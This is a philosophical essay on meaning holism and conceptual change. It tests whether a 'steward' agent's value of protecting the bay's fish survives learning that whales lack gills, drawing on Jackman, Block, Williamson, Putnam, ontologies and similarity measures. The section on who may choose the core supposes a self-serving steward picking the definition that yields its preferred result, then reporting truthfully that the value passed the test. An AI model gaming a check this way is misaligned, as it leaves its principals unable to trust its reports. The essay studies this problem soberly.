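Jackman takes his account of reference from N. L. Wilson's Principle of Charity. A speaker's words refer to whatever would make most of the speaker's beliefs true, with deeply held beliefs counting for more than casual ones. If someone comes to believe that elephants are afraid of mice, most of the beliefs they express with "elephant" are still true of elephants, so the word still refers to elephants. If I keep calling salamanders "lizards", my word doesn't come to include salamanders, because I am more firmly committed to the beliefs that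 lizards are reptiles and that I mean by "lizard" what zoologists do.

We can try this on the steward before its discovery. "Fish" could refer to the 80 animals with gills or to all 100. If it refers to the 80, the steward's general beliefs that fish have gills and cold blood are true, but 20 beliefs of the form "that one is a fish" are false. If it refers to the 100, those 20 beliefs are true but the general beliefs are false. Suppose each of the 20 beliefs has a weight of 1, the general beliefs together have a weight of G, and the steward's other beliefs are equally true either way. Then "fish" refers to the 80 if G is more than 20, and to the 100 if G is less than 20.

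The belief about the biscuits is true on either reading, so it adds the same amount to both readings and "fish" still refers to what it did before. The reply does explain stability in this case, which the identical-role test got wrong.

In the whale case, the verdict depends on G. If G was 30, "fish" referred to the 80 all along, so a steward that adopts successor A has kept its value and corrected an error, while one that adopts B has drifted. If G was 10, "fish" referred to the 100, so adopting A is drift and adopting B preserves the value. These verdicts are definite, which is more than we had before, but we supplied the number that produced them. Jackman says the weights reflect how entrenched a belief is and warns that the maximising isn't strictly numerical, but he gives no way to measure entrenchment that would settle a close case.

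In close cases, a small change in role can also change a value alarmingly. Suppose G is 21, and the steward reads about lungfish and becomes slightly less committed to the idea that fish have gills, so that G falls to 19. The steward has learned nothing about the bay, and the role of "fish" has hardly changed, yet the word now applies to 20 more animals and the steward's value has grown by a quarter. Jackman accepts that enough small changes can add up to a change of meaning. On a many-to-one function, most changes of role don't affect a value but a few affect it greatly, and the size of the change in role is a poor guide to its effect.

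The reply also creates a problem for anyone who began from conceptual role semantics. Jackman himself allows that theories which identify content with inferential role may be unable to avoid instability. The reply requires meaning to be something the role picks out, such as a set of animals, rather than the role itself. According to the Encyclopedia's notes, holists also can't separate meaning from use altogether, since the connection between the two was the reason for believing in holism to begin with.

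Values raise a further difficulty of their own. Charity, as Jackman states it, maximises true beliefs, and wants are neither true nor false. Suppose a steward has spent ten years guarding the whales above all and would have been appalled to hear that they were outside its brief. Its devotion adds nothing to the count of true beliefs unless it is also reflected in what the steward believes. Jackman allows that some of the relevant commitments may not be beliefs, so perhaps we could give the devotion its own weight. If that weight were large enough, "fish" would refer to the 100 animals even with G at 30.

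## Testing a chosen core of inferences

Molecularists think the fish-shaped biscuits cause trouble only because the identical-role test counts too many inferences. A steward that learns what the café sells keeps its concept of a fish, because the inference from fish to biscuits is not in the concept's core, the few inferences that fix what "fish" means. To apply the molecularist test, we list the inferences in the core and check whether the agent still accepts them under its new theory. If it does, the concept has survived, whatever else the agent now believes.

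Two inferences are obvious candidates for the core of the steward's "fish". One runs from "fish" to "has gills". Successor A keeps this inference and B gives it up, so with this core A preserves the value. The other runs from "large animal that lives wholly in water" to "fish". Whales never leave the water, so B keeps this inference and A gives it up. (If we left out "large animal", the core would take in the seaweed.)

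Neither inference is enough by itself. An inference *from* "fish" only limits what the word can include. If 30 of the 80 animals with gills are tuna, a steward that came to count only the tuna as fish would pass the gills test. An inference *to* "fish" only limits what the word can leave out, so a steward that extended the word to everything alive in the bay, including the weed, would pass the other test.

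| Core | A: the 80 with gills | B: all 100 | Only the 30 tuna | Everything alive in the bay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish have gills | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Large animals that live wholly in water are fish | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Both of these | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fish are all and only the large animals with gills | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Before the discovery, the steward accepted the first two inferences and might well have called both obvious. But no set of animals can include all 100 and also contain only animals with gills. If both inferences were in the core, nothing in the bay could satisfy the old concept once the facts about whales were known, and the value would have lost its object. So depending on which inferences it includes, a core can be too weak to pick out one successor or too strong for any successor to satisfy.

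### Four ways of choosing the core

Michael Dummett believes in a core because of how people learn to speak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that holism seems to imply that nobody could learn any part of a language before mastering all of it. Children do learn language in parts, so understanding a word must require only a fragment of the language. A holist can answer that a child learns a series of small, complete languages of its own rather than parts of ours. But then the child and its parents never speak the same language, and it is hard to see how they communicate.

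Dummett's argument gives us some reason to expect a core, but it doesn't help much in finding one. Most children can point to a fish long before they have heard of gills, and many would also point to a whale, which favours B. But a zoology student may relearn the word starting with gills, which favours A. Also, whatever first teaches someone a word need not go on fixing its meaning.

Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts*, identifies a concept by its possession condition, which states what a thinker must do to have it. To have the concept *and*, a thinker must find it compelling to move from "p and q" to "p", from "p and q" to "q", and from "p" and "q" together to "p and q". The thinker must find these steps compelling without deriving them from anything else. For a concept such as *red*, the condition mentions experiences as well as inferences. Peacocke then adds a rule that takes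 us from the condition to what the concept refers to. Under this rule, *and* refers to whatever function makes all three steps preserve truth.

We could therefore ask what the old steward found compelling without further grounds. It probably believed that fish have gills because it had read so or had cut one open, so that belief rested on evidence and stays outside the core. If it immediately recognised any big swimming shape as a fish, that recognition is a better candidate for the core, and B wins. But *and* is an unusually tidy concept. A steward might accept no inference about fish without further grounds, and then its concept would have no core of Peacocke's kind.

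In his 1996 paper "Analyticity Reconsidered", Boghossian separates two things philosophers have meant by "analytic". A statement is metaphysically analytic if its meaning alone makes it true, and he agrees with Quine that no statement is. A statement is epistemically analytic if understanding it is enough to justify believing it. Boghossian thinks this second kind survives Quine's criticism, because we can give a word its meaning by treating certain inferences as valid and letting the word stand for whatever makes them valid. Logicians can introduce "if" or "and" in this way.

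On this approach, the core is whatever people hold fixed in giving the word its meaning. If the owner of the bay had written into the steward's contract that "fish" shall mean any large animal with gills, then A would preserve the value and the news about whales would not threaten it. But few people stipulate what they mean by "fish". Stipulations can also fail, as they would if the owner had included both of the inferences that turned out to conflict. Adding "if anything meets these conditions" would keep the contract from containing a falsehood, but the steward would still have nothing to protect.

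In *Coming to Our Senses*, Michael Devitt chooses the core by asking what we need meanings for. We credit people with thoughts partly to explain and predict what they do, and partly to learn about the world from what they think. Devitt counts an inferential property as part of a meaning if it serves those purposes, and leaves out the rest. Applied to the steward, this test selects different inferences for different listeners. Someone who hears it report a fish off the north rocks, and wants to know whether the water there has oxygen, needs "fish" to imply "has gills". A ship's captain who hears the same report only needs to know that something large is swimming there.

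### Does "some" really lead to "all"?

Devitt's criterion is also his answer to the second step of the short argument for holism. In *A Case for Semantic Localism*, a chapter of the same book, he considers the objection that there is no principled basis for separating the few inferential properties that constitute a meaning from all the others, so only tokens that share every inferential property share a meaning. Devitt replies that explanatory purpose is a principled basis. Similarly, a biologist who says that some of an animal's properties make it a whale doesn't have to concede that its scars and its present position do so too.

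Even without a principled basis, the step to holism may fail. Paweł Balcerak (2009), in *Fodora i Lepore'a krytyka semantyki ról pojęciowych*, distinguishes two kinds of molecularism. A semantic property is weakly molecular if an expression can have it only when some other expressions have it too, and these may differ from case to case. Balcerak compares this to being a sibling, since nobody can be a sibling unless someone else is, but different people have different siblings. A property is strongly molecular if there are particular expressions that can have it only together. He argues that Fodor and Lepore's argument from molecularism to holism works on only one of these readings.

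It is easy to see why the weak reading resists. If being a sibling requires at least one other sibling, it doesn't follow that everybody is a sibling. Similarly, two people might have to share some inferences about fish in order to share the concept, without there being any one inference that they must share. Chun-Ping Yen, in *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, also argues for dependence without holism. ("Anatomism" is Fodor and Lepore's word for the view that an expression's meaning depends at least partly on its relations to other expressions.)

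The weak reading makes the test harder to use. A steward with a strong core can check each inference on a list. With a weak core, it can lose any single inference and still have its concept, though presumably not if it loses most of them, so there is no list of required inferences to check.

### Two boys and a word for a drink

Block (1995) poses a harder challenge to the core in *An Argument for Holism*. Bruce and Walter are ten-year-old twins who live in different parts of a country. The word "grug" refers to beer in Bruce's part and to whiskey in Walter's, but the boys don't know enough to tell. Each would say that grug is a brownish liquid that makes grown-ups act funny and would be peculiar to drink with breakfast. The twins are exactly alike inside, so "grug" has the same narrow meaning for both.

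By the age of twelve, Bruce has learned that his grug is cheap and comes in small cans, and Walter has learned that his is expensive and comes in litre bottles. Each has also learned what people in the other part of the country call "grug", so each now has a home "grug" and a foreign "grug". Block argues from this as follows.

1. For each boy, home "grug" and foreign "grug" differ in narrow meaning, much as "beer" and "whiskey" do for us.
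2. Bruce's foreign "grug" has the same narrow meaning as Walter's home "grug", because the boys believe the same things about it apart from whose word it is.
3. So the two home words now differ in narrow meaning.
4. They were the same when the boys were ten, so at least one has changed, and as the cases are symmetrical, both have.

The twins' concepts changed when they learned about prices and packaging, which would hardly be in anyone's core. This is a problem for molecularists. Fodor had suggested that one's narrow concept of a thing changes only when one learns what the thing really is, but neither twin learned anything about malt, hops or distilling. Block thinks that reading a newspaper in a single sitting can change concepts in the same way.

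Block's argument starts by comparing two words in one boy's head and ends by comparing two boys, and it assumes that "same narrow meaning" is a single relation throughout. Hartry Field, who independently came up with a similar argument, rejects this assumption. Block defends it but admits that the comparisons work differently. Within one person at one time, two mental files are enough for two narrow meanings, even if both files have the same entries. Block says he used to be in this position with pandas, when he knew only that there were two kinds. Between people, we judge sameness of narrow meaning by what they believe. Block therefore concludes only that if there is one kind of narrow content, it is holistic, and if there are several, holism may be true but "it loses its sting".

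A molecularist might reply that, in the panda example, separate files would stop a person from confusing the two animals even if the labels on both files meant the same. Perhaps Bruce's two words likewise differ in where he files things and not in what they mean, in which case step 1 fails. But a core that leaves out cans and prices has the uncomfortable consequence that Bruce's words for beer and whiskey mean the same. Block would ask how such meanings help explain what Bruce does.

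The argument also applies only to narrow meaning. Suppose that Bruce, at ten, wants to try grug when he grows up. If Block is right, the narrow content of this desire has changed by the time he is twelve. But beer would satisfy it at both ages.

### Competent people who reject the core

Timothy Williamson objects that people can reject even the best candidates for a core inference and still understand the word. One of his characters, Peter, denies that every vixen is a vixen. Peter thinks that a sentence with "every" is true only if there is at least one thing of the kind, and he believes a conspiracy theory that foxes don't exist. Another, Stephen, rejects the same sentence because, on his theory of vagueness, borderline vixens keep it from being true. Despite these theories, both men learned "every" the way we did, understand what we say with it and talk to the rest of us without difficulty.

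Williamson also cites a real logician, Vann McGee, who rejects the rule that lets us infer B from "if A, then B" together with A. McGee's counterexample is the American election of 1980, in which Ronald Reagan led the polls, Jimmy Carter was second, and John Anderson, another Republican, was far behind. People could reasonably believe that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. They could also reasonably believe that a Republican would win. But they could not reasonably conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter would surely have won in that case. McGee may be wrong about the rule, but nobody doubts that he knows what "if" means.

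Defenders of a core have two replies. They can say that Peter and McGee still feel inclined to make the inference but override that inclination for theoretical reasons. The core would then consist of what people are disposed to infer rather than what they endorse on reflection. But someone who has held such a theory for thirty years may no longer feel inclined to make the inference at all. Alternatively, defenders can say that Peter means what we mean because he defers to the rest of us, so the core he depends on is ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the question remains controversial, although philosophers are increasingly confident that some analytic/synthetic distinction is workable.

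Whichever reply is right, the steward's acceptance of an inference is weak evidence of which concept it has. A steward that has stopped inferring "has gills" from "fish" may still have its old concept, either because it retains the old disposition without acting on it or because it has always deferred to zoologists. And if a logician can give up a basic rule for "if" without losing the concept, it would be surprising if having the concept "fish" required inferring "has gills".

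### A definition that physicists gave up

Williamson's characters are mistaken, or at least eccentric, but in "The Analytic and the Synthetic" (1962) Hilary Putnam considers a case in which a whole science rightly dropped a defining principle. Before Einstein, physicists could have defined kinetic energy as ½*mv*² (half a body's mass times the square of its speed). Relativity replaced this formula with one that gives nearly the same results at low speeds. The new figure is less than one per cent higher at a tenth of the speed of light, but more than three times as high at nine tenths.

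Physicists after Einstein thought they had discovered something about the same quantity Newtonians called "kinetic energy", and it is hard to fault them. But if ½*mv*² was the core of "kinetic energy", they had a new concept and were not correcting any Newtonian belief about kinetic energy. Putnam explains how they could be studying the same quantity: "energy" appears in a great many laws, and its identity depends on the cluster of them. Physicists can give up any one of these laws, even the one they call the definition, as long as enough of the others hold. This view resembles Balcerak's weak molecularism.

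The steward could find itself in the same position. Suppose it had put "has gills" in the core, and then learned that a few of the 80 animals lose their gills with age and breathe air. It would very likely say it had learned something odd about fish, but by the core test it would have lost the concept, and the value with it.

A molecularist can consistently hold that "kinetic energy" changed its meaning and that nobody minded because it still referred to the same quantity. On that view, a change of core is a poor sign that a value has changed, since an engineer who wanted to keep the kinetic energy of a collision low wanted the same thing before and after reading Einstein.

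Putnam didn't think every concept was like this. Barton, Fabry and Ethier (2024), in *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies*, mention his "one-criterion" concepts, such as *bachelor*, *widow* and *pediatrician*, for which there is only one way to tell whether they apply. The core test works well on these. A charity for widows can learn almost anything about their lives and still be sure whom it was set up to help. The concept *fish* is much more like *energy* than like these one-criterion concepts.

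### One core for each situation, or several at once

Akeel Bilgrami keeps the idea of a core but lets it vary with the situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes a word's aggregate content, which depends on everything the speaker believes, from its local content, which depends only on the beliefs that matter in the situation. If someone offers you sugar with your coffee, the beliefs that matter are that sugar is sweet and has a certain look, and you probably share those even if your other beliefs about sugar differ. So you can both mean the same thing by "sugar" in that situation, even though your aggregate contents differ.

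In the bay, this explains rather well why both successors seem natural. When the water is losing oxygen, the belief that fish have gills matters, and animals that breathe air are irrelevant. When a company wants to run ships through the bay, the relevant belief is that fish are large and get hit, and the whales are as much at risk as the rest. The steward could adopt A for the first problem and B for the second without changing what it means locally. But if its single budget forces it to choose between pumps that would help only the 80 and a speed limit that would help all 100, both sets of beliefs matter at once, and local content doesn't determine which to choose.

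The Encyclopedia raises two other problems. First, people who disagree by definition don't share all the relevant beliefs. Bilgrami can restrict local content to the beliefs they do share, but their behaviour also depends on the point at issue, so the restricted content explains less of what they do. Second, shared beliefs become immune to error. If two people both believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, and the question is what product comes from a single plant, then Bilgrami's account guarantees that "sugar" is a correct answer, although it is false. If the owner and the steward had discussed oxygen before the discovery, "all the fish here have gills" would likewise have been beyond doubt in that conversation, even though the whales called that belief into question.

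Eric Lormand proposes that each symbol has many meanings at once. *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content* (Margolis and Laurence, 1998) describes his proposal and then argues against it. Lormand groups a concept's inferential links into "units", each of which is a rough test for applying the concept. One unit for *bird* might be "feathered flying animal", and another "thing called 'a bird' by mommy". Each unit is one of the concept's meanings, so two people can share a meaning while differing in others, and a new belief may change one unit and leave the rest alone. A steward with the units "animal with gills", "big swimmer of this bay" and "what the owner calls a fish" might keep two of these three meanings through a change of theory.

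Margolis and Laurence reply that the units are themselves made of concepts, which a holist must also allow to change. Suppose a child learns something new about feathers. This changes *feather*, and so the unit "feathered flying animal", and so *bird*. The child believes that birds are animals, so *animal* changes, then *human*, then *mommy*, and finally the unit containing *mommy*, which was supposed to stay the same. Lormand allows that some units might consist of basic concepts that don't depend on others, or that we might count what a word refers to as another of its meanings. Either would help, but Margolis and Laurence point out that all the stability would then come from the part of the theory that isn't holistic.

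Another of their objections holds even if the units are stable. One child may wrongly believe that birds sometimes croak and that Susie is afraid of them, while his brother correctly believes both things about frogs. The first child's *bird* could then share more units with his brother's *frog* than with his brother's *bird*, so counting shared units doesn't tell us which concept is the successor of which. The steward has a similar problem with the whales. They are big and swim in the bay but lack gills, and the number of units they satisfy doesn't settle whether the steward should protect them.

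### Writing the core down

Unlike most people, engineers who build formal ontologies write down what they mean. An ontology here is a document that lists the classes in a domain and states in a logical language how they are related. Medical ontologies build on one another, so if unrestricted holism were true, adding a new heart disease to one of them would change the meaning of "disease" in all the others. Barton and colleagues ask how far such a change spreads, and consider several definitions of what a class term means.

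On the first definition, a term's meaning is its formal definition, a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. But many terms don't have one, and chains of formal definitions must end in undefined terms or run in a circle. The second definition therefore takes a term's meaning to be every necessary or sufficient condition for it that follows from the statements the ontology's creator has tagged as analytic. The third keeps only the necessary conditions and drops tautologies. Barton and colleagues prefer the third because it covers what is true of every member of a class.

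Suppose an ontology's only statement is "squirrels are animals". If we add "koalas are animals", we learn nothing new about what it takes to be a squirrel, so "squirrel" keeps its meaning on both the second and third definitions. If we add "black squirrels are squirrels", we add a sufficient condition for being a squirrel, which changes the meaning of "squirrel" on the second definition but not on the third. So on the third definition, a new subclass doesn't usually affect the class above it, but a new condition on "animal" also applies to squirrels and koalas.

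Changing the meaning of one term can still change the meaning of another. If the creator adds the analytic statement that no A is a B, it follows that no B is an A, so the meaning of "B" changes as well. And if every A is either a C or a D, any new condition the creator imposes on both C and D also applies to A.

Suppose the steward's ontology contains "fish have gills" and "whales are fish", and it then learns that whales have no gills. Because there are whales in the bay, the three statements can't all be true, and the steward must drop one. If it drops "whales are fish", it adopts A, and the necessary conditions on "fish" stay the same. If it drops "fish have gills", it adopts B, which changes the meaning of "fish" if that statement was tagged as analytic. But if the steward tags both "fish have gills" and "whales have no gills" as analytic, then "no fish is a whale" follows as a new necessary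 condition on "fish", so even A changes the word's meaning.

The third definition's exclusion of sufficient conditions matters beyond the squirrel example, because it also removes B's best argument. The core that favoured B was that large animals living wholly in water are fish, which is a sufficient condition for being a fish. Under the third definition, A can violate this condition without changing what "fish" means. Under the second, the condition counts if it has the tag, and a steward that adopts A has then changed its concept.

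What a term means depends on which statements are tagged as analytic, and Barton and colleagues acknowledge that the creator of an ontology decides this by fiat. In one of their examples, an ontology contains two true statements about a class called "VH": its members are the vertebrates with a heart, and they are the vertebrates with a kidney. If the creator tags the first as analytic, the term refers to vertebrates with hearts, and having a kidney is only a useful clue that might mislead. If the creator tags the second instead, the term refers to vertebrates with kidneys, and having a heart is the clue. Barton and colleagues say that hardly anyone in the field currently uses such tags. For those who reject the analytic-synthetic distinction altogether, they suggest using the necessary conditions that follow from *all* the statements in the ontology. For the steward, this would make the biscuits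 part of the meaning again, since it is true of every fish that the café sells something of roughly its shape.

The formal statements may also fail to pin down what the terms refer to. An ontology might define a chair as whatever has a chair function, and a chair function as a function that belongs to a chair. If we replaced "chair" with "table" throughout, all the statements would still be true. Explanations in ordinary language help only up to a point, because people can understand those differently too. *From conceptualization to operationalized meaning via ontological components* (Fabry, Barton and Éthier, 2025) treats such explanations as no less important than the logical axioms for conveying what a term means. Barton and colleagues leave open how to extend their account to terms for relations, such as "is part of". This matters here because the steward's value depends as much on "protects",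 which is also a relation, as on "fish".

One of their devices is useful to the steward whatever the right definition is. In these ontologies a term is an arbitrary identifier, and the familiar word is only a label attached to it. Putnam imagined that cats might turn out to be robots sent from Mars. Barton and colleagues point out that an ontology could then keep its old term for a kind of animal, which would have no instances on Earth, and move the label "cat" to a new term for the robots. The steward could likewise have one identifier for the 80 animals and another for the 100, each with a fixed meaning, and attach the label "fish" to either. It would then have to say which identifier its value goes with, and moving the label could no longer change the value by accident.

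### Who may choose the core, and when

It is reasonable to let the creator of a new technical term decide which inferences are its core. This is more worrying for a value, because the choice of core determines what gets protected. The steward has less work under A, the shipping company would also prefer A, and people who love whales would prefer B. If any of them may choose the core after the discovery, they can choose the one that gives the result they want and then truthfully report that the value has passed the test.

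Choosing the core in advance prevents this. But a core chosen in advance is a guess about which beliefs will hold up, and physicists before Einstein would have included ½*mv*² as the formula for kinetic energy. Writing "has gills" into the contract protects the owner's value against a self-serving steward, but a discovery in zoology could still make that definition wrong. It might be better to ask the owner about cases, such as "What if one of these animals turned out to breathe air?" We would learn more about what the owner wants from the answers than from a definition, though nobody can ask about every case.

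More than one choice may also be legitimate. Brigandt (2004) argues in *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change* that we can individuate some scientific concepts in different ways, and that a term may for some purposes stand for a single concept shared by a whole field. If the owner meant "fish" as zoologists do, the zoologists' core is the relevant one, and the steward's private habits of inference don't matter. If the owner meant the animals that could be seen from the house, zoology has no special authority. Barton and colleagues warn against changing the meaning of somebody else's term. They also warn against changing the meaning of one's own term once it is public, because other people may already rely on it. It is better to introduce a new term or, if the old one is somebody else's, to suggest the change to its author.

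That is sensible advice as long as the steward can ask the owner. If the owner has died without ever thinking about air-breathing animals, and the steward had no view about them either, there was no fact about the old core to discover. Whoever names a core now is making a new decision about which animals to protect, and should have to defend it as one.

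## Measuring how close the old and new meanings are

If nobody can say which of a concept's inferences must stay fixed, perhaps none must, as long as most stay roughly the same. On this view, a steward that hears about fish-shaped biscuits changes its concept of fish only negligibly, and one that stops counting whales as fish changes it rather more. Holists can still say that every inference matters, because most matter only a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Harman, Block, Paul Churchland and Brandom among the philosophers who have answered the instability objection this way, and Pollock (2020) among the more recent ones.

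The survival of a value then becomes a matter of degree. A steward could refuse any successor concept whose closeness to the old one falls below a threshold it has set. It would need a way to calculate that closeness, and the result would have to relate to which animals end up protected.

### A score for each successor

One simple method is to list some features and record how likely the steward thinks a fish is to have each one. Before the discovery, the steward believed that all 100 animals lived in water and had gills, that none was warm-blooded, and that 20 were whales.

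| Probability that a fish ... | Before | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| lives in water | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| has gills | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| has warm blood | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| is a whale | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

We score a successor by taking the difference between its figure and the old one in each row, averaging the differences and subtracting the average from 1. Successor A differs from the old concept by 0.2 in the last of the four rows and matches it in the others. Its average difference is 0.05, so it scores 0.95. Successor B differs by 0.2 in two rows and scores 0.90.

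By this measure, A is closer to the old concept, even though it takes 20 whales off the list that the patrols were covering and B takes off no animals. With a threshold of 0.95, the steward would accept A and reject B.

B does worse because it still counts the whales as fish, so it has to accommodate the steward's discovery that they lack gills and have warm blood. A new belief about the same animals affects the score in the same way as a change in which animals the word covers. Holists have long had trouble telling a change of belief from a change of meaning, and measuring similarity of meaning instead of sameness doesn't solve that problem.

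### Shared beliefs and chosen dimensions

Jerry Fodor thought that similarity could not help the holist. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, quote the argument from his 1998 book on concepts. Your concept of George Washington might resemble mine because we share many beliefs about him. If we literally share those beliefs, then some of our beliefs have identical contents, but similarity was supposed to replace identity of content. If the beliefs are only similar, we have explained the similarity of concepts by the similarity of beliefs, and we still don't know what similarity of content is.

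The steward's table has this problem. The row for gills compares two probabilities on the assumption that "gills" meant the same before and after the news about whales. A holist can't assume that, because the news changed the role of "gills" too.

Another objection goes back to Nelson Goodman: any two things are similar in some respect. A whale and a lighthouse, for example, are both large and near the sea. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, add that similarity can't be a rough version of truth either, since dogs are similar to cats but it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats. To say anything useful, we have to name the respects in which two meanings must be alike.

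Churchland represents concepts as regions of a space whose dimensions stand for properties. In his example of faces, each dimension is a feature such as nose width, and faces that look alike lie close together. He draws three dimensions for simplicity but thinks people probably use at least twenty. Fodor and Lepore point out that closeness only reflects similarity if the dimensions stand for the right properties. If we replace nose width with the person's weight, closeness in the space no longer predicts which faces look alike.

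The steward's scores are just as sensitive to the choice of features.

| Features counted | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The four in the table | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Only "lives in water" and "is a whale" | 0.90 | 1 |
| The four, plus 16 that neither successor changes | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With two features, the two successors swap ranks. With 20, both score almost perfectly, although A still drops 20 animals. Features that neither successor changes are easy to find (fish can't read, fish are bigger than mice), and each one brings the average difference closer to zero. With 200 features, A would score 0.999. A steward can therefore meet any threshold below 1 by adding enough of these features to its list.

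To defend one list against the others, we would have to say which features belong to the meaning of "fish" and which are just things the steward believes about fish. Fodor and Lepore conclude that this is the analytic/synthetic problem again, stated in geometrical terms. Weighting the features doesn't avoid this problem. In their example, you and I agree that being well read is relevant to judging both philosophers and engineers, but I think it matters for philosophers and you think it matters for engineers. There seems to be no principled way to say how different that makes our concepts.

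They also ask what gives the dimensions themselves their meaning. Explaining it by their place in the same space would be circular. If the dimension for redness gets its content from a causal relation to red things, then the concept *dog* could presumably get its content from a causal relation to dogs, and the space would not be needed to explain what the concept means.

These objections show that a similarity score such as 0.95 is useless until we know what went into calculating it, but they don't show that meanings are never similar.

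### What a similar want is worth

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of content would be useful even if we could measure it, and this argument bears more directly on values. Their best case is the practical syllogism, which says that someone who wants P, and believes that P won't come about unless they do Q, will try to do Q, other things being equal. This principle is plausible only if P is the same in the want and in the belief. Someone who wants a diamond and knows where to get an imitation one has no particular reason to go there, even though imitation diamonds are made to be as similar to diamonds as possible. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may also be very similar to one without, but minds exist in large part to tell such things apart.

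This is right but incomplete. People do act successfully on approximate contents. A navigator with a slightly inaccurate chart usually reaches port, because the chart's errors are small in the respect that matters to a ship. Wrong depths would matter more than wrong colours. So similarity can support practical reasoning if we know that the remaining differences don't matter to the goal, but we can't learn that from the score of 0.95.

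Small differences can also grow when concepts combine. Suppose the owner asks for a tracking tag on the biggest fish in the bay. Under B the steward tags a whale, and under A it tags a tuna. The concepts of a fish under A and B are fairly close by any of the lists above, but "the biggest fish" picks out different animals. This illustrates Fodor and Lepore's general argument that compositionality preserves sameness of content but not similarity of content.

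Two sets can also be similar without sharing any members. Fodor and Lepore note that the male students in a college's final year resemble the female ones far more than they resemble rocks or prime numbers, though the two groups don't overlap. If a charity for the women began paying the men instead, it would be serving a very similar group but would have abandoned everyone it was set up to help. When a value concerns particular individuals, the relevant measure is therefore overlap.

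The reverse also happens. As the Encyclopedia observes, someone who has never visited Omaha may share almost no beliefs about it with a person who grew up there. Both can still want Omaha to get a new bridge. If the owner of the bay lives abroad and knows nothing about fish except that they swim, the owner's concept will score badly against the steward's on any long list of features, whether or not they want the same animals protected.

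### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

In his 1998 reply to Fodor and Lepore, Churchland no longer required two minds to have the same dimensions. Two spaces with different numbers of dimensions can contain arrangements of points with the same shape, much as a triangle drawn on paper can match a triangle in a room, and we can compare those shapes directly. His evidence that such comparisons work came from Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell in San Diego.

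Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, whose fuller version came out in 2000, worked with artificial neural networks. Each of these had a layer of "hidden" units between its input and its output. When such a network receives an input, its hidden units take on a pattern of activity, and we can treat this pattern as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. The method has three steps:

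1. Give both networks the same inputs and record the point that each input produces.
2. Within each network, measure the distance between every pair of points.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. It is 1 if the distances in one network rise and fall in exact proportion to those in the other, and 0 if they have no such relation.

Nobody has to interpret the dimensions or match them between the two networks. Rotating, shifting or rescaling a space doesn't change the result.

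In the main experiment the networks learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample consisted of measurements of a colour's strength at 12 wavelengths. Laakso and Cottrell presented the samples in four formats, as if to four species with different eyes: as decimal numbers, as binary digits, as bumps of activity spread over several units, and as serial numbers in a list sorted by colour. They trained five networks on each format, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights.

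Networks trained on the same format ended up with very similar spaces, with correlations above 0.87 in every case. Correlations between networks trained on the decimal, binary and bump formats were all above 0.8, although the binary inputs themselves had correlated with the other two at only about 0.6. The spaces of the serial-number networks were somewhat less similar to the rest. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units and report that the representations were again similar.

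The method answers one of Fodor and Lepore's claims, that we could never find out whether two spaces with different dimensions contain similar sets of relations. It shows that we can find out, and that the relations are sometimes similar. But all these networks learned the same five colour labels, whereas in a theory change the classification itself is in doubt. The experiment would have been closer to the steward's case if half the networks had learned to call turquoise green and the other half to call it blue.

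Fodor and Lepore reply that Churchland has confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties the thinker ascribes to things, and similarity in one doesn't guarantee similarity in the other. They also argue that a match can disappear when a mind acquires new dimensions. Suppose you and I agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. You also rate things for how alive they are, which I don't, and you think rocks are livelier than turtles. Our concepts match perfectly in the space we share, but it would be odd to call them similar. The steward might go through such a change if it had never thought about how animals breathe. Its new concept could agree with the old one in every respect it used to consider and differ in the one it has just discovered.

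A high correlation can also hide the change that concerns us. Suppose a steward distinguishes 1,000 things around the bay, of which 100 are the large swimmers and 900 are boats, birds and so on. For simplicity, two things are at distance 0 if they are in the same group and distance 1 if they are in different groups. The steward then moves the 20 whales into a group of their own. This changes the distance only between each whale and the other 80 swimmers, which is 1,600 of the 499,500 pairs. The correlation between the old and new distances is about 0.99.

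Neuroscientists, psychologists and AI researchers now widely use this type of comparison, called representational similarity analysis. They have used it to compare the brains of different species and to study whether artificial networks represent images as primates do. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that the findings have often been contradictory, and show how researchers can draw mistaken conclusions about mechanism from them. This could happen with the animals in the bay. One network might separate the whales from the rest by their lack of gills, and another by their tails, which are horizontal where a tuna's is vertical. Both networks could produce exactly the same distances between these animals but disagree about a flatfish, which has gills but swims on its side, so that its tail is horizontal too. Matching representations in two separately trained systems are therefore good evidence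 about the cases compared, but weaker evidence about new cases, which theory change tends to involve.

### Finding the successor by relations alone

Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to pair because they had given both networks the same inputs. Goldstone and Rogosky asked whether one could also work out the pairing. Their program, ABSURDIST, receives two tables of distances between concepts, one for each mind, with no shared labels and no information about the world. It uses these distances to try to match the concepts in one mind to those in the other.

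The program creates a link for every possible pair, so two minds with 15 concepts each need 225 links. Each link has a strength between 0 and 1, which starts near 0.5 and changes step by step according to

net input = αE + βR − χI.

E is any outside evidence that the two concepts match, and in the basic tests its weight α is zero. I is competition from other links to the same concepts, and it pushes the program towards one partner for each concept. R is support from relations. To judge whether *q* in one mind matches *x* in the other, the program takes every other possible pair, *r* and *y*, and compares the distance from *q* to *r* with the distance from *x* to *y*. Nearly equal distances support the link between *q* and *x*, and they count for more if the program already has a strong link between *r* and *y*. The matches therefore develop together and support one another.

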